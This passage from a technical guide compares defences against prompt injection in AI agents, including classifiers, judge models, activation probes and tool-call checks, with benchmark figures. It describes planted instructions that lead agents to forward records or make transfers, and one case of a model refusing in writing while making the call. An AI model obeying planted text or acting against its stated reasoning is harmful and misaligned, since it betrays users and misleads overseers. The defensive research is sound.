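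Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card* describes two models, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. The larger is about a thirty-fifth the size of Shieldstral, Mistral's small policy-reading guard. Both Prompt Guard models start from versions of DeBERTa, a Microsoft text encoder that turns a whole text into numbers in one pass and, unlike a chat model, doesn't generate text. Meta trained them to convert those numbers into scores for two labels, "benign" and "malicious". The clinic's software sends in the text of an email and gets back a score, so nobody has to write a policy or interpret a worded answer.

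The detector can process at most 512 tokens at a time, or roughly 400 English words. Meta advises deployers to split longer texts into segments and scan them in parallel. A 2,000-token letter becomes four segments, and the software flags it if any segment scores above the threshold. Overlapping the segments is sensible, because a sentence on a boundary then appears whole in at least one of them.

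Prompt Guard 2 cannot judge authority directly because its input doesn't include who sent the letter or what the receptionist asked the assistant to do with it. Meta therefore trained it to detect a common sign of misplaced authority, text that explicitly tries to override earlier instructions. The "malicious" label covers such text even if it is harmless or unlikely to succeed. Text in a supplier's invoice that tells an AI system to disregard its instructions is suspicious whoever wrote it.

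#### The label that Meta dropped

The first Prompt Guard had a wider scope. Meta's *Model Card* for that version lists three labels: benign, jailbreak and injection. The injection label covered "out of place" commands and any instructions directed at a language model, even polite ones, such as a request on a web page to recommend one product over all others. Meta suggested screening users' messages only for jailbreaks, because users need freedom to give instructions. It suggested screening third-party text for both, reasoning that documents and web pages should not contain anything that reads like a prompt.

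In version 2, Meta removed the injection label because it had found the objective "too broad to be useful" in practice. The model card doesn't elaborate, but a likely reason is that ordinary documents, like those in the clinic's inbox, contain many instructions. A classifier that receives only the text has little basis for distinguishing instructions meant for the assistant from those meant for the receptionist.

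With the label removed, Prompt Guard 2 is not designed to detect a plainly worded request that never mentions earlier instructions, such as the one about Thursday's appointment. Even with the label, the first version caught only 71.4% of a set of difficult planted instructions from sources outside its training data, at a false positive rate of 1% and counting an alarm on either label.

#### The energy penalty

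Version 2 also changed the training loss, the number that training minimizes. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the model grows more certain of that label. A model can become extremely certain about harmless training texts by learning their incidental features, which don't help it classify a clinic's mail.

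Meta's remedy adapts an idea from image recognition. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, wanted image classifiers to recognise pictures unlike any in their training data. They computed a quantity called energy from the classifier's raw scores *z*. For a classifier with two labels, and with the method's temperature setting at 1, it is

E = −log(e<sup>z(benign)</sup> + e<sup>z(malicious)</sup>).

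If either raw score is large, the energy is a large negative number. Liu and colleagues trained classifiers to give familiar pictures low energy and unfamiliar ones high energy. Meta added a penalty for large negative energy on harmless texts. The card describes this penalty only in words, but in the form that Liu and colleagues used for unfamiliar pictures, the loss on a harmless text would be

loss = cross-entropy + λ · (max(0, m − E))²,

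where *m* is the energy below which the penalty starts and λ sets its weight.

Suppose *m* is −4. A harmless email with raw scores of 2 for "benign" and −2 for "malicious" has an energy of about −2, so there is no penalty, and the model already gives the right label a probability of 98%. Scores of 8 and −8 would raise that probability further, but the energy would be about −8 and the penalty 16λ, which outweighs the tiny gain in cross-entropy unless λ is very small. Memorising what the harmless examples look like therefore does little to lower the loss, and the best remaining way to lower it is to get better at recognising attacks.

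#### Meta's private test

Meta tested both versions on a private set of jailbreaks and harmless texts, drawn from different datasets than the training data. It set each model's threshold so that the model flagged 1% of the harmless texts. The first version detected 21.2% of the English jailbreaks, the new 86-million-parameter model 97.5%, and the smaller new model 88.7%.

In the same test, the AUROC rose only from 0.987 to 0.998. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The old model could have a high AUROC and very low recall if, for example, just under 2% of harmless texts scored higher than almost 80% of the attacks. Those few texts barely affect the AUROC, but keeping the false positive rate at 1% means setting the threshold so high that most attacks fall below it. When a developer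 reports only an AUROC, the clinic cannot tell whether the detector has this problem.

Meta credits the new loss for the improvement, which is plausible because the penalty targets overconfidence on harmless text. But Meta also expanded the training data and doesn't report a test in which only the loss changed. The 97.5% figure comes from a test on direct jailbreaks, so it doesn't measure how many planted instructions the detector would find in the clinic's mail.

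### AgentDojo and Meta's comparison of detectors

Most researchers studying planted instructions use *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a simulated environment for testing agents under attack. It has four applications: an office workspace with email and calendar, the messaging service Slack, travel booking, and banking. Each has its own tools, user tasks and attacker goals. Every user task is paired with every attacker goal in the same application, so the workspace's 40 tasks and six goals give 240 test cases. Across all four applications, 97 tasks and 27 goals give 629 cases.

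Many of the attacker's goals involve no harmful content, so a content guard has nothing to flag. In the travel application, for example, one user task is to book the cheapest top-rated hotel in London, and one attacker goal is to book the most expensive hotel in Paris.

In each case, the agent calls tools to carry out the user's request, and one tool returns data containing text the attacker planted. Ordinary code then compares the application's state before and after the run to check whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model for this check because a planted instruction that fooled the agent might also fool the scoring model. The results are the share of user tasks completed without an attack, the share completed under attack, and the attack success rate.

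OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, completed 69% of the tasks without an attack. Under attack, it completed 50% and carried out the attacker's goal in 48% of cases. Debenedetti and colleagues then added a detector from the security company ProtectAI, a small DeBERTa classifier like Prompt Guard, and stopped the agent whenever the detector flagged a tool result. The attack success rate fell to about 8%, but the agent completed only 21% of its tasks under attack. Some of that loss occurred because stopping after a real attack also leaves the user's task unfinished, but Debenedetti and colleagues concluded that the detector raised too many false alarms.

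Meta tried to account for this loss of usefulness by comparing how much each detector reduced successful attacks in AgentDojo when the agents' usefulness fell by 3%. *Cybersecurity for Agents*, a news summary of the LlamaFirewall research, reports that the tests covered ten language models and that 17.6% of attacks succeeded with no protection. The last column applies Meta's reductions to that 17.6% rate.

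| Detector | Reduction in successful attacks | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 17.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86 million | 81.2% | 3.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22 million | 78.4% | 3.8% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 67.6% | 5.7% |
| ProtectAI | 22.2% | 13.7% |
| Deepset | 13.5% | 15.2% |
| LLM Warden | 12.9% | 15.3% |

ProtectAI's detector cut successful attacks by over 80% in the test by Debenedetti and colleagues, but by only 22% in Meta's. The two teams used different agents, but much of the gap is probably due to how many harmless texts the detector was allowed to block. At a sensitive setting, it catches most attacks but also flags many harmless texts. When it is set to let harmless texts through, it misses most attacks. Prompt Guard 2 does much better under this constraint. Its 22-million-parameter version performs almost as well as the larger one in English, so it would suit a clinic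 whose mail is all in English. It falls further behind in other languages because its base encoder is not multilingual.

Meta ran both this comparison and the private test on its own product, though other teams can repeat the AgentDojo comparison because the environment is public. The choice of attacks also favours Prompt Guard 2. Most of AgentDojo's standard attack texts are obvious, for example because they tell the model to put its earlier task aside, and Meta trained the detector to recognise this behaviour. The 81.2% is therefore little evidence of how well the detector handles plainly worded injected requests. Tests by outsiders, covered in a later section, are a better guide to ordinary use.

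AgentDojo's fixed attacks have also become a weaker test of the strongest models. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that they succeed less than 10% of the time against DeepSeek-v4-Pro with no detector. Adding a detector called PIGuard cut that rate to zero, but it also reduced the share of tasks the model completed when not under attack from 89.5% to 54.4%, a loss that outweighs the added protection. A clinic running a smaller model has more to gain from a detector. Kale and Vishwanath tested six open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters, and one of the standard attack texts succeeded in 9% to 30% of runs, depending on the model.

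### A general language model as judge

The clinic can ask a general language model whether an email contains planted instructions, instead of training a classifier to detect them. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that also removes the instructions. Before the agent sees a tool result, the software prompts the language model, acting as a judge, to check it for an injection. If the judge finds one, it copies out the offending words. The software finds those words in the original, allowing for differences in spacing and punctuation, deletes them, and passes the rest to the agent.

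A judge can also take the user's request into account. If the receptionist asked for a summary of today's mail and an email contains a request to change Thursday's diary, the judge can detect the mismatch even if the wording is innocent. This comes much closer to testing whether the instruction is authorized than searching for suspicious phrases does.

The comparison is less informative when the user delegates a lot. If the receptionist says "deal with whatever is in the inbox", moving an appointment might be what the receptionist wants. *AutoDojo* generated new attacks for AgentDojo's tasks and found a related pattern. On the banking tasks, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defence, attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user's request left most to the agent and 13.9% of the time when it was fully specified. The pattern was generally similar with filters in place. The clinic can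 therefore make injection harder by giving the assistant narrow tasks, whichever detector it uses.

Shi and colleagues tested their method on AgentDojo with GPT-4.1 as the agent. Without a defence, 54.5% of the attacker's goals succeeded with at least one of four attack texts, but none did when GPT-4.1 also acted as the judge. The judge missed 0.13% of the contaminated tool results and wrongly flagged 0.56% of the clean ones. In the same test, ProtectAI's classifier missed 22% and wrongly flagged 28%. The agent also completed 72% of its tasks under attack, compared with 64% without a defence, because it could carry on with the cleaned text instead of stopping.

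The same model was therefore easy to hijack as an agent but very accurate as a judge, where it only had to detect planted instructions and did not have to act on the text. The wording of the prompt can greatly affect a judge's accuracy. The older GPT-3.5 missed 60% of contaminated results when the prompt mentioned "prompt injection", a term it did not recognize, without defining it. With a definition in the prompt, it missed 16% but wrongly flagged 11% of clean results.

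A clinic that wants to keep patients' mail on its own server needs an open model as its judge. Shi and colleagues tested three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, wrongly flagged 63% of clean results when it answered directly and missed 76% of contaminated ones when it reasoned first. The 8-billion-parameter model missed 27% of contaminated results without reasoning and 16% with it. The 32-billion-parameter model made almost no errors either way, but the clinic would have to run it on every document, which would cost much more than running a small classifier. A judge also reads the attacker's words, so an attacker can address it directly. WARD's developers anticipated this when they trained their web guard.

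Deleting the planted words can make the assistant's output wrong. The University of Illinois' *SecFid* project gives the example of an assistant translating product reviews, one of which contains an instruction. The assistant could obey the instruction, translate it, or leave it out. Measures of attack success treat the last two as equally safe, but a translation with a sentence missing is wrong. If the receptionist asks for a translation of a patient's letter, the clinic may prefer to show the suspicious sentence with a warning rather than remove it.

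### Probes that read the main model's activations

The streaming version of Qwen3Guard has small classifiers attached to its hidden states, the vectors a language model computes for each token at each layer. A probe is a similar classifier attached to the hidden states of the main model, here the clinic's assistant. It adds very little computation because the assistant computes those hidden states anyway.

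Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained the simplest kind of probe on agents working in AgentDojo. Each time an agent had read its latest input and was about to write, they took the hidden state **h** from one layer at the last position and computed

p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(w · h + b)</sup>).

Training sets the weights **w** and the number *b* so that *p* is near 1 if the latest tool result contains an injection and near 0 otherwise. The labels don't depend on whether the agent obeyed the injection, because the clinic wants a warning about planted text before the assistant acts on it.

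Dong and colleagues tested probes on eight open-weight models, from 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. The probes reached an AUROC between 0.934 and 0.979 on combinations of application, attack and agent instructions that shared nothing with the training set. The paper reports the layer that scored best on this same test, so a deployer who has to pick a layer beforehand should expect a slightly lower AUROC. A useful probe needs few examples, since 256 were enough to reach 0.909 for Qwen3-8B.

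The hidden states carried this signal even in agents that obeyed the planted instruction. Dong and colleagues based a defence on this gap. When the probe raises an alarm, the software inserts a short passage about injection at the start of the model's reasoning, and the model continues from there. On difficult AgentDojo settings, this cut the attack success rate from 47.2% to 2.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to zero for Qwen3.5-27B. Unlike blocking, this defence lets the agent continue the user's task after a false alarm.

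#### What the probe has learned

A probe may detect something other than the injection. Most of the harmless examples used to train such probes come from other moments in the same attacked runs, so they differ from the attacks in timing and length as well as in content. Kale and Vishwanath trained a classifier on seven numbers describing only the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts. Without using the model's hidden states, it reached an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.98, close to that of the probes.

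They then built harder comparisons and ran probes trained with the method of Dong and colleagues on six open models. Next, they retrained the probes with two kinds of matched examples added, clean copies of the same moments and harmless notices formatted like the attack. The results below are medians over the six models, using a threshold of 0.5 and applications included in the probes' training.

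| Text the agent has just read | Flagged by the standard probe | Flagged after training on matched examples |
|---|---|---|
| The same tool result without the injection | 80% | 17% |
| A harmless notice in the attack's formatting | 98% | 11% |
| A harmless instruction to a human reader | 90% | 33% |
| The attacker's request in plain text | 98% | 96% |

The retrained probe is far better, and it still catches plainly worded requests, which Prompt Guard 2 is not designed to detect. The third row is most relevant to authority. Even after retraining, the probe flags a third of the sentences like the one about the laptop, so it partly responds to the presence of an instruction rather than to whose instruction it is. Kale and Vishwanath left such sentences out of the training data to test how the probe would handle them. A clinic could probably improve the results by adding examples from its own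 mail to the training data.

Because of these false alarms, Kale and Vishwanath treat a probe as a first filter that sends suspicious tool results to a slower check, such as a judge model. They report that Anthropic already runs injection probes on tool results in many of its products.

#### Which signal to read

Probes can outperform text classifiers on harmless messages that contain alarming words. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B the role of a customer-service assistant and tested detectors on attacks and on 100 harmless questions with injection-like vocabulary. A probe on layer 24 of 36 reached an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.709 for ProtectAI's classifier. Most of the attacks came from the user rather than from a planted document, so the result is less certain for instructions hidden in emails.

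Wen and colleagues chose that layer by experiment. In runs where the model was obeying an attack, they replaced the hidden state at one layer with the average from runs where it had resisted. This changed little at layers up to 18, but at layer 24 it made the model resist about 90% of the time. Dong and colleagues, however, got their strongest probe results for Qwen3.5-9B from the second of its 32 layers, so a deployer should try every layer of its own model on examples kept back from training.

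In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) distinguish detecting an injection from detecting whether it succeeded. They adapted five methods to two open-weight models and tested how well each method could tell successful attacks, and separately failed ones, from the same 1,000 harmless inputs. On a Qwen model, PIShield, a probe trained to tell clean inputs from injected ones, had an AUROC of 0.898 for failed attacks but only 0.637 for successful ones. Attention Tracker, which measures how far the model's attention has shifted away from the user's instruction, did better on successful attacks (0.949) than on failed ones (0.691). The second model, from Google's Gemma family, showed the same pattern. The clinic could use a signal like Attention Tracker's to stop the assistant and one like PIShield's to log attempted attacks.

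### What each design needs access to

| Design | What it receives | What the deployer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Small classifier | The text alone, in segments | A copy of the text and very little computing power |
| Judge model | The text and, if supplied, the user's request | A copy of the text and a capable language model |
| Probe | The main model's hidden states after it reads the whole conversation | Access to the main model's internals, and labelled examples to train on |

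A customer who uses a closed model through its owner's servers normally cannot read the hidden states, so only the owner can attach a probe. The clinic can attach one because it runs an open-weight model on its own machine. Gupta and Tembey also consider this access realistic for anyone who runs an open-weight model. Open weights let an attacker practise on a copy of the clinic's model, but they also let the clinic detect injection with a probe, which most customers of closed models cannot do.

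Those customers have a workaround. Dong and colleagues fed Qwen3-8B the records of other models' conversations and applied Qwen3-8B's probe to the resulting hidden states. It detected injections about as well as the probes trained on the other models themselves. A deployer could therefore run a small open model alongside a closed one just to produce hidden states for the probe, but would have to process every conversation twice.

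A probe works only with the model it was trained on, because hidden states are arranged differently in other models. The clinic should train and test the probe again if it replaces its assistant's model or retrains that model substantially. It can keep its classifier or judge, since both take only text as input.

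## Checks on what an agent plans and does

Suppose the receptionist asks the clinic's assistant to summarise the morning's messages. One message, apparently from another practice, politely asks for three patients' records to be sent to an outside address. An injection detector that reads only the message has little evidence of an attack, because practices do send each other such requests. When the assistant then proposes a tool call to forward the records, the problem is much easier to see, because summarising messages does not require sending anything.

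A check at this point can compare the receptionist's request with what the assistant is about to do. If the assistant ignores the planted request and writes the summary, there is no action to stop, so the check can let it continue.

*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) gives a small example of attacks that an input detector missed. In six runs of a simulated banking agent with planted instructions, the agent made an unauthorised transfer four times, whether or not Meta's Prompt Guard 2 screened the tool results. The agent never read the planted text in the other two runs, so the detector stopped none of the attacks that reached it. Six runs are far too few to estimate a rate.

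Content guards also do badly on tool calls, especially those caused by prompt injection. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on individual tool calls together with the conversation that led to them. Llama Guard 3 caught 81% of the unsafe calls in a set built around harmful user requests, but only 22% of those in AgentDojo, where the user's request is innocent and a third party plants the harmful instruction. Qwen3Guard caught 85% in the first set and under 2% in AgentDojo.

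### From a proposed action to a verdict

The software that runs the agent has to intercept each tool call before executing it. Mou and colleagues describe the check as a function

y = f(a, H, u, T),

where *u* is the user's request, *H* is the history of earlier actions and their results, *a* is the proposed action with the agent's reasoning, and *T* is the set of tool definitions. The verdict *y* is safe, controversial or unsafe. At the clinic, *u* is the request for a summary, *H* includes the morning's mail, and *a* is the call to forward the records, with its recipient and attachments. *T* tells the checking model that this function sends mail outside the clinic.

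One way to make the comparison is to work out beforehand which actions the request needs. In *PlanGuard* (2026), a separate planner receives only the user's instruction and the tool definitions, and lists the expected actions. For the summary, these might be opening the inbox and reading each message. The software checks each call the agent proposes against the list. It allows a call that matches and blocks one that uses an unlisted tool, such as the forwarding function. If the tool is on the list but the parameters differ, a language model judges whether the difference is just formatting, such as a date written another way, or a change of purpose.

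A fixed list works well for a summary but badly for an open-ended request such as "deal with whatever is in the inbox". *SIEVE* (2025) therefore also derives a plan from the trusted request but lets the agent depart from it as new information comes in. This makes the check harder, because planted instructions also arrive as new information.

The deployer decides what happens after each verdict. *RAIL Guard* (Verma, Prasun and Kumar, 2026) uses three verdicts (allow, warn and block), each with a risk score and an explanation. The clinic could let the assistant read messages freely, block any forwarding during a summary, and escalate doubtful cases to the receptionist, showing the recipient and the attachments. The receptionist can add information the software lacks, such as whether the other practice asked for the records.

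### AlignmentCheck and the rest of LlamaFirewall

LlamaFirewall, which Meta released in 2025, runs several scanners at different stages of an agent's work. Prompt Guard 2 screens incoming text, and AlignmentCheck examines what the agent plans and does. CodeShield looks for insecure patterns in code the agent writes. It matters less to a clinic whose assistant only handles mail and appointments. Meta's *LlamaFirewall Architecture* says that deployers can also add their own text patterns or short prompts. The clinic could use either to look for patient numbers in outgoing mail.

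AlignmentCheck is a prompt for a general language model, with a few worked examples of the task. According to Meta's documentation page *AlignmentCheck*, the model compares the agent's actions with the user's stated objective over the whole run, so it can catch injections that look harmless in isolation. Meta's *How to use LlamaFirewall* shows the input, a list of messages containing the user's request, followed by what the assistant wrote at each step. The output is a decision, a reason and a score. For the clinic, a useful result would be "block", with the reason that the user asked for a summary and the assistant is sending records to an outside address.

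Meta used Llama 4 Maverick as the checking model. It has 400 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active at a time, according to Protect AI's *Llama 4 Series Vulnerability Assessment*. Using only some of the parameters at a time speeds up the computation, but the server still has to store all 400 billion. At two bytes each, they take up 800 gigabytes, fifty times the memory of the graphics card that can run Shieldstral. Users who follow Meta's setup instructions avoid this by supplying a key to Together, a company that hosts models. A clinic that chose an open-weight model to keep its mail in-house would then send the conversation to Together for checking.

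The clinic probably doesn't need a 400-billion-parameter model like Maverick to check for planted instructions. *ToolRosetta* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) compared eleven guards on the same tool calls. On the calls from AgentDojo, Maverick caught 90% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 28% of the safe ones. StepGuard, a 4-billion-parameter guard trained for this job, caught 99% and wrongly flagged 4%. Maverick used a general assessment prompt rather than AlignmentCheck's, so these are not AlignmentCheck's error rates. StepGuard did much worse on calls that followed harmful user requests, where it caught 83% of the unsafe calls and wrongly flagged 32% of the safe ones.

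### Attacks stopped and work lost

Meta tested LlamaFirewall in AgentDojo. Vaughan (2026), in *LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI*, reports the results:

| Protection | Attack success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.5% | "Minimal loss" |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | No separate figure |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.7% |

Together, the two scanners stopped nine out of ten attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but the agents completed five fewer of every hundred tasks, a drop of about a tenth from what they completed without protection. Prompt Guard 2 alone reduced task completion only slightly, so most of the loss probably came from AlignmentCheck. False alarms can interrupt work at any time, even though the scanners help only when someone attacks.

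Prompt Guard 2 cut the attack success rate to 3.3% in Meta's comparison of detectors, so the 7.5% here is probably due to a less sensitive threshold.

If the scanners' misses were independent, 17.6% × (7.5 / 17.6) × (2.9 / 17.6), or about 1.2%, of attacks would succeed against the two combined. The measured rate is 1.75%, so attacks that get past one scanner seem a little more likely than average to get past the other. Even so, adding the lightweight detector to AlignmentCheck stopped about 40% of the attacks that AlignmentCheck alone let through.

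Meta also tested AlignmentCheck on a private set of attacks. It detected 83% of them with a false positive rate of 2.5%, according to *Cybersecurity for Agents*. Chennabasappa and colleagues call the scanner "still experimental".

#### Stopping the agent or correcting it

Mou and colleagues ran LlamaFirewall independently of Meta, with other models in place of AlignmentCheck. LlamaFirewall ends the agent's run when it detects an attack. Mou and colleagues also tried giving the agent the checking model's explanation and letting it continue instead. Their own checking model, TS-Guard, has about 7.6 billion parameters. All the figures below come from AgentDojo.

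| Agent's model | Protection | Attack success rate | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 56.2% | 26.9% |
| GPT-4o | LlamaFirewall with GPT-4o-mini | 3.0% | 24.5% |
| GPT-4o | LlamaFirewall with TS-Guard | 1.0% | 20.8% |
| GPT-4o | TS-Guard with feedback | 1.2% | 42.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | None | 17.6% | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | LlamaFirewall with GPT-4o-mini | 2.8% | 33.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | LlamaFirewall with TS-Guard | 1.1% | 36.5% |
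| Qwen2.5-14B | TS-Guard with feedback | 1.8% | 42.7% |

The GPT-4o agent completed twice as many tasks with feedback as it did when LlamaFirewall stopped it on TS-Guard's verdict, and attacks succeeded at nearly the same rate. At the clinic, the assistant would be told that forwarding the records has nothing to do with the receptionist's request, drop that step and finish the summary. The quality of the checking model still matters, because when Mou and colleagues gave the agent feedback from two other guards, it completed fewer tasks than with no guard.

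LlamaFirewall was less effective against indirect injections from another benchmark, Agent Security Bench. With GPT-4o-mini as the checking model, it cut the attack success rate from 80% to 19% for the GPT-4o agent. The AgentDojo results may therefore overstate how well it would protect a clinic whose tools and mail differ from those in the benchmark.

Verma and colleagues found a much smaller benefit from checking actions. They gave four commercial models 400 scenarios involving tools, such as handling health records or administering a computer system. The models took unsafe actions in 10.6% of runs with no guard, 8.1% with a guard that evaluated only text, and 7.7% with one that evaluated the proposed call. The difference between the two guards could easily be due to chance. Letting the agent revise a blocked plan lowered the rate to 7.1%, and task completion barely changed under any of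 the guards. The scenarios covered unsafe actions in general, so they are weaker evidence about planted instructions than AgentDojo. Still, the results suggest that checking the action instead of the text isn't enough by itself to make a guard much better.

### Mozilla.ai's test of open guards

In *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, the software organisation Mozilla.ai reports its tests of downloadable guards on two tasks that most of them had not been built for. The first task was to detect injections in 11,250 emails and 22,550 tables from the BIPIA benchmark. Every BIPIA item contains an attack, so Mozilla.ai added 11,248 harmless prompts from another dataset before running ten small classifiers on the mixture.

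PIGuard was the only detector to do well on both formats, catching 96% of the attacks in emails and 94% of those in tables. Sentinel caught 82% in emails but only 2% in tables, and the second version of ProtectAI's detector caught 58% in emails and 4% in tables. Several others caught every attack but raised many false alarms.

Mozilla.ai reports a precision of 79% for PIGuard on the email test, which means that PIGuard flagged about 2,900 of the harmless prompts, or 26%. Mozilla.ai considers this permissive enough, but a clinic could hardly use a detector that stopped a quarter of its ordinary mail. The true rate for the clinic might be higher or lower, because all the emails in the test carried attacks and the harmless prompts came from a different source. A classifier could therefore have scored well partly by recognising emails.

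The second task was to detect faulty function calls. Mozilla.ai gave 13,054 examples from HammerBench to two open judge models, FlowJudge and GLIDER, which accept any written criteria. Each example contained a conversation, the list of available tools and the call an agent had chosen. A call was correct if it supplied enough parameters, was relevant to the user's request, and used a function on the tool list.

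Neither judge was reliable. GLIDER reached an F1 score of 0.38 and FlowJudge 0.09. Adding three worked examples to FlowJudge's prompt raised its score to 0.5, but its verdicts changed from run to run. Agreement between runs had a Cohen's kappa of about 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In one case FlowJudge gave three different explanations for the same correct call, and wrongly marked it down in two of them. Mozilla.ai concludes that protection for function calls has critical gaps, but notes that newer guards, including a later Granite Guardian, show signs of progress.

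This test covers malfunctions rather than attacks. The call to forward the clinic's records could use a real function and include every required parameter, so only the relevance criterion would catch it. A judge that can't apply that criterion consistently to ordinary mistakes is unlikely to apply it consistently to a hijacked assistant.

### Why text-only guards miss tool use

A tool definition gives a function's name, purpose and accepted parameters. Without this definition, a guard may be unable to distinguish a call named "share" that saves a file to the clinic's own folder from one that sends it to a stranger. Many guards don't take tool definitions as input. According to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard*, the template for Meta's Llama Guard holds a user's prompt, an optional reply and a list of harm categories. Prompt Guard 2 takes a single piece of text.

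Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, calls this "an architectural constraint, not just a training-data gap", and left both guards out of his tests on attacks involving tools. This is slightly overstated for Llama Guard, because a developer can include the tool definitions, the history and the proposed call as text in the prompt. Mou and colleagues tested content guards on much the same material. But a guard that learned to classify subject matter will mostly keep doing so, as the low recall of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard shows. The workaround is impractical for Prompt Guard 2 because its limit is 512 tokens, and splitting a longer text would separate the user's request from the call.

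Guards that accept tool calls can classify the same call very differently depending on how the agent writes it. Demirkiran and Ernstberger rewrote calls from the usual structured format as shell commands, the typed instructions that many coding agents use, without changing what the calls did. TS-Guard's false positive rate on AgentDojo rose from 8% to 29%. The results of three other specialised guards changed even more, while those of StepGuard and the leading commercial models hardly changed. A short program that converted the commands back into the original format removed the problem, though it would not work for arbitrary code.

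Sometimes a guard and the agent's model use incompatible formats for function calls. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) leaves out results for the ToolSafe system with GPT-5.1. ToolSafe requires the agent to write its calls as plain text with particular labels, but GPT-5.1 tends to use its built-in format, so most of its calls never ran. An agent whose calls never run would look very safe in a test that counted only successful attacks. The clinic should first try any such guard on ordinary tasks, with the exact model and tools it plans to use.

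### Influenced text, unreliable reasoning and delay

The checking model may read words that the attacker wrote. PlanGuard's planner avoids this because it never receives the mail, but the model that judges differences in parameters also reads the agent's reasoning, which may repeat what the mail said. Demirkiran and Ernstberger found such repetition in AgentDojo. When they removed the agent's reasoning from the input, Claude Sonnet 5's false alarm rate fell by about 3 percentage points, and it caught as many unsafe calls as before. The repeated text had made the guard flag too many safe calls, but an attacker would want it to make the guard miss unsafe ones.

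Even without an attacker's influence, a model's written reasoning may not match what it does. Verma and colleagues saw this once in 1,600 unguarded runs, when a model refused in writing to change a file's permissions while calling the tool to change them. Such open contradictions seem to be rare, but an agent can also give an innocent reason for a harmful call, or no reason. Vaughan points out that AlignmentCheck has little to examine if the agent writes out little of its reasoning. The reasoning is still useful, since Llama 4 Maverick raised more false alarms and missed more unsafe calls without it. The clinic's check should use the reasoning as context but base its verdict on the recipient and attachments in the call itself.

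Each check also takes time, and an agent may make many calls to complete one task. SIEVE uses its plan as a quick first test to avoid running a language model on every action. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) runs three checks on each step at the same time, so that the agent waits only for the slowest. Meta plans to speed up AlignmentCheck by training a smaller model to imitate the large one, according to The Daily Pac's *Meta AI Open-Sources LlamaFirewall* (2025).

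Vaughan also suggests reducing the delay by running AlignmentCheck after the tool call instead of before it. That is reasonable when the assistant opens a message or looks up a free appointment, because the software can still stop the assistant before its next step. But once the assistant has emailed the records to a stranger, the clinic can't get them back, so any call that sends something out has to wait for the verdict.

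## Thresholds, false alarms and running costs

If the clinic lowers its guard's threshold, the guard catches more attacks but also flags more harmless texts. Raising the threshold does the reverse. A better guard can reduce both missed attacks and false alarms.

Raising a detector's threshold to reduce false alarms can make it miss nearly all attacks. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen injection detectors on tool results from AgentDojo. At the default threshold of 0.5, one of them, PIGuard, caught nearly three quarters of the planted instructions and wrongly flagged 20% of the harmless results. When Liu raised the threshold until PIGuard flagged only 1% of harmless results, it caught 2.1% of the planted instructions. One harmless result, a confirmation that a password had changed, scored 1.00, so almost any threshold would have flagged it.

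In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) saw a similar pattern in a detector they had trained. They gave it harmless prompts on subjects close to security, such as how to design a system prompt. About 63% of the prompts scored 0.1 or less and 32% scored 0.9 or more. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 would therefore have prevented false alarms on only about one prompt in twenty.

Changing the input text can sometimes help more than moving the threshold. AgentDojo puts a field name in front of each value in a tool result. When Liu removed these names, PIGuard's false positive rate at the default threshold fell from 20% to 6.7%, with almost no change in recall. But with the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, PIGuard still caught only 3% of the attacks.

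Saha and Husain (2026) warn in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* that people often keep the default threshold of 0.5 without checking that it suits their task. The clinic can check by scoring a sample of its own harmless mail and finding the threshold that flags an acceptable share. The sample has to be fairly large, because if a guard flags 10 of 1,000 harmless messages, the true rate could still be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%. Liu set each detector's 1% threshold on the same texts used to test it, which makes the detectors look better than they would at a clinic, where the threshold has to be fixed before the mail arrives.

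### How many alarms are real

Suppose a company runs the assistant for hundreds of clinics and screens 100,000 texts a day, of which 100 are attacks. It uses the larger Prompt Guard 2 model, which caught 97.5% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate in Meta's private test of jailbreaks. (Recall may be far lower on text unlike that test.) The share of alarms that are real, also called precision, is

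precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F),

where π is the share of texts that are attacks, R is recall and F is the false positive rate. The top of the fraction is the share of all texts that are attacks the guard catches, and the bottom adds the harmless texts it flags.

On an average day, the guard catches 97 or 98 of the 100 attacks. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless texts, which is 999 false alarms. Because harmless texts outnumber attacks by 999 to one, only about one alarm in eleven is real, even though the guard makes few mistakes of either kind.

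| Attacks among 100,000 texts | False positive rate | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 97.5 | 2.5 | 999 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 975 | 25 | 990 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 97.5 | 2.5 | 100 | 49% |

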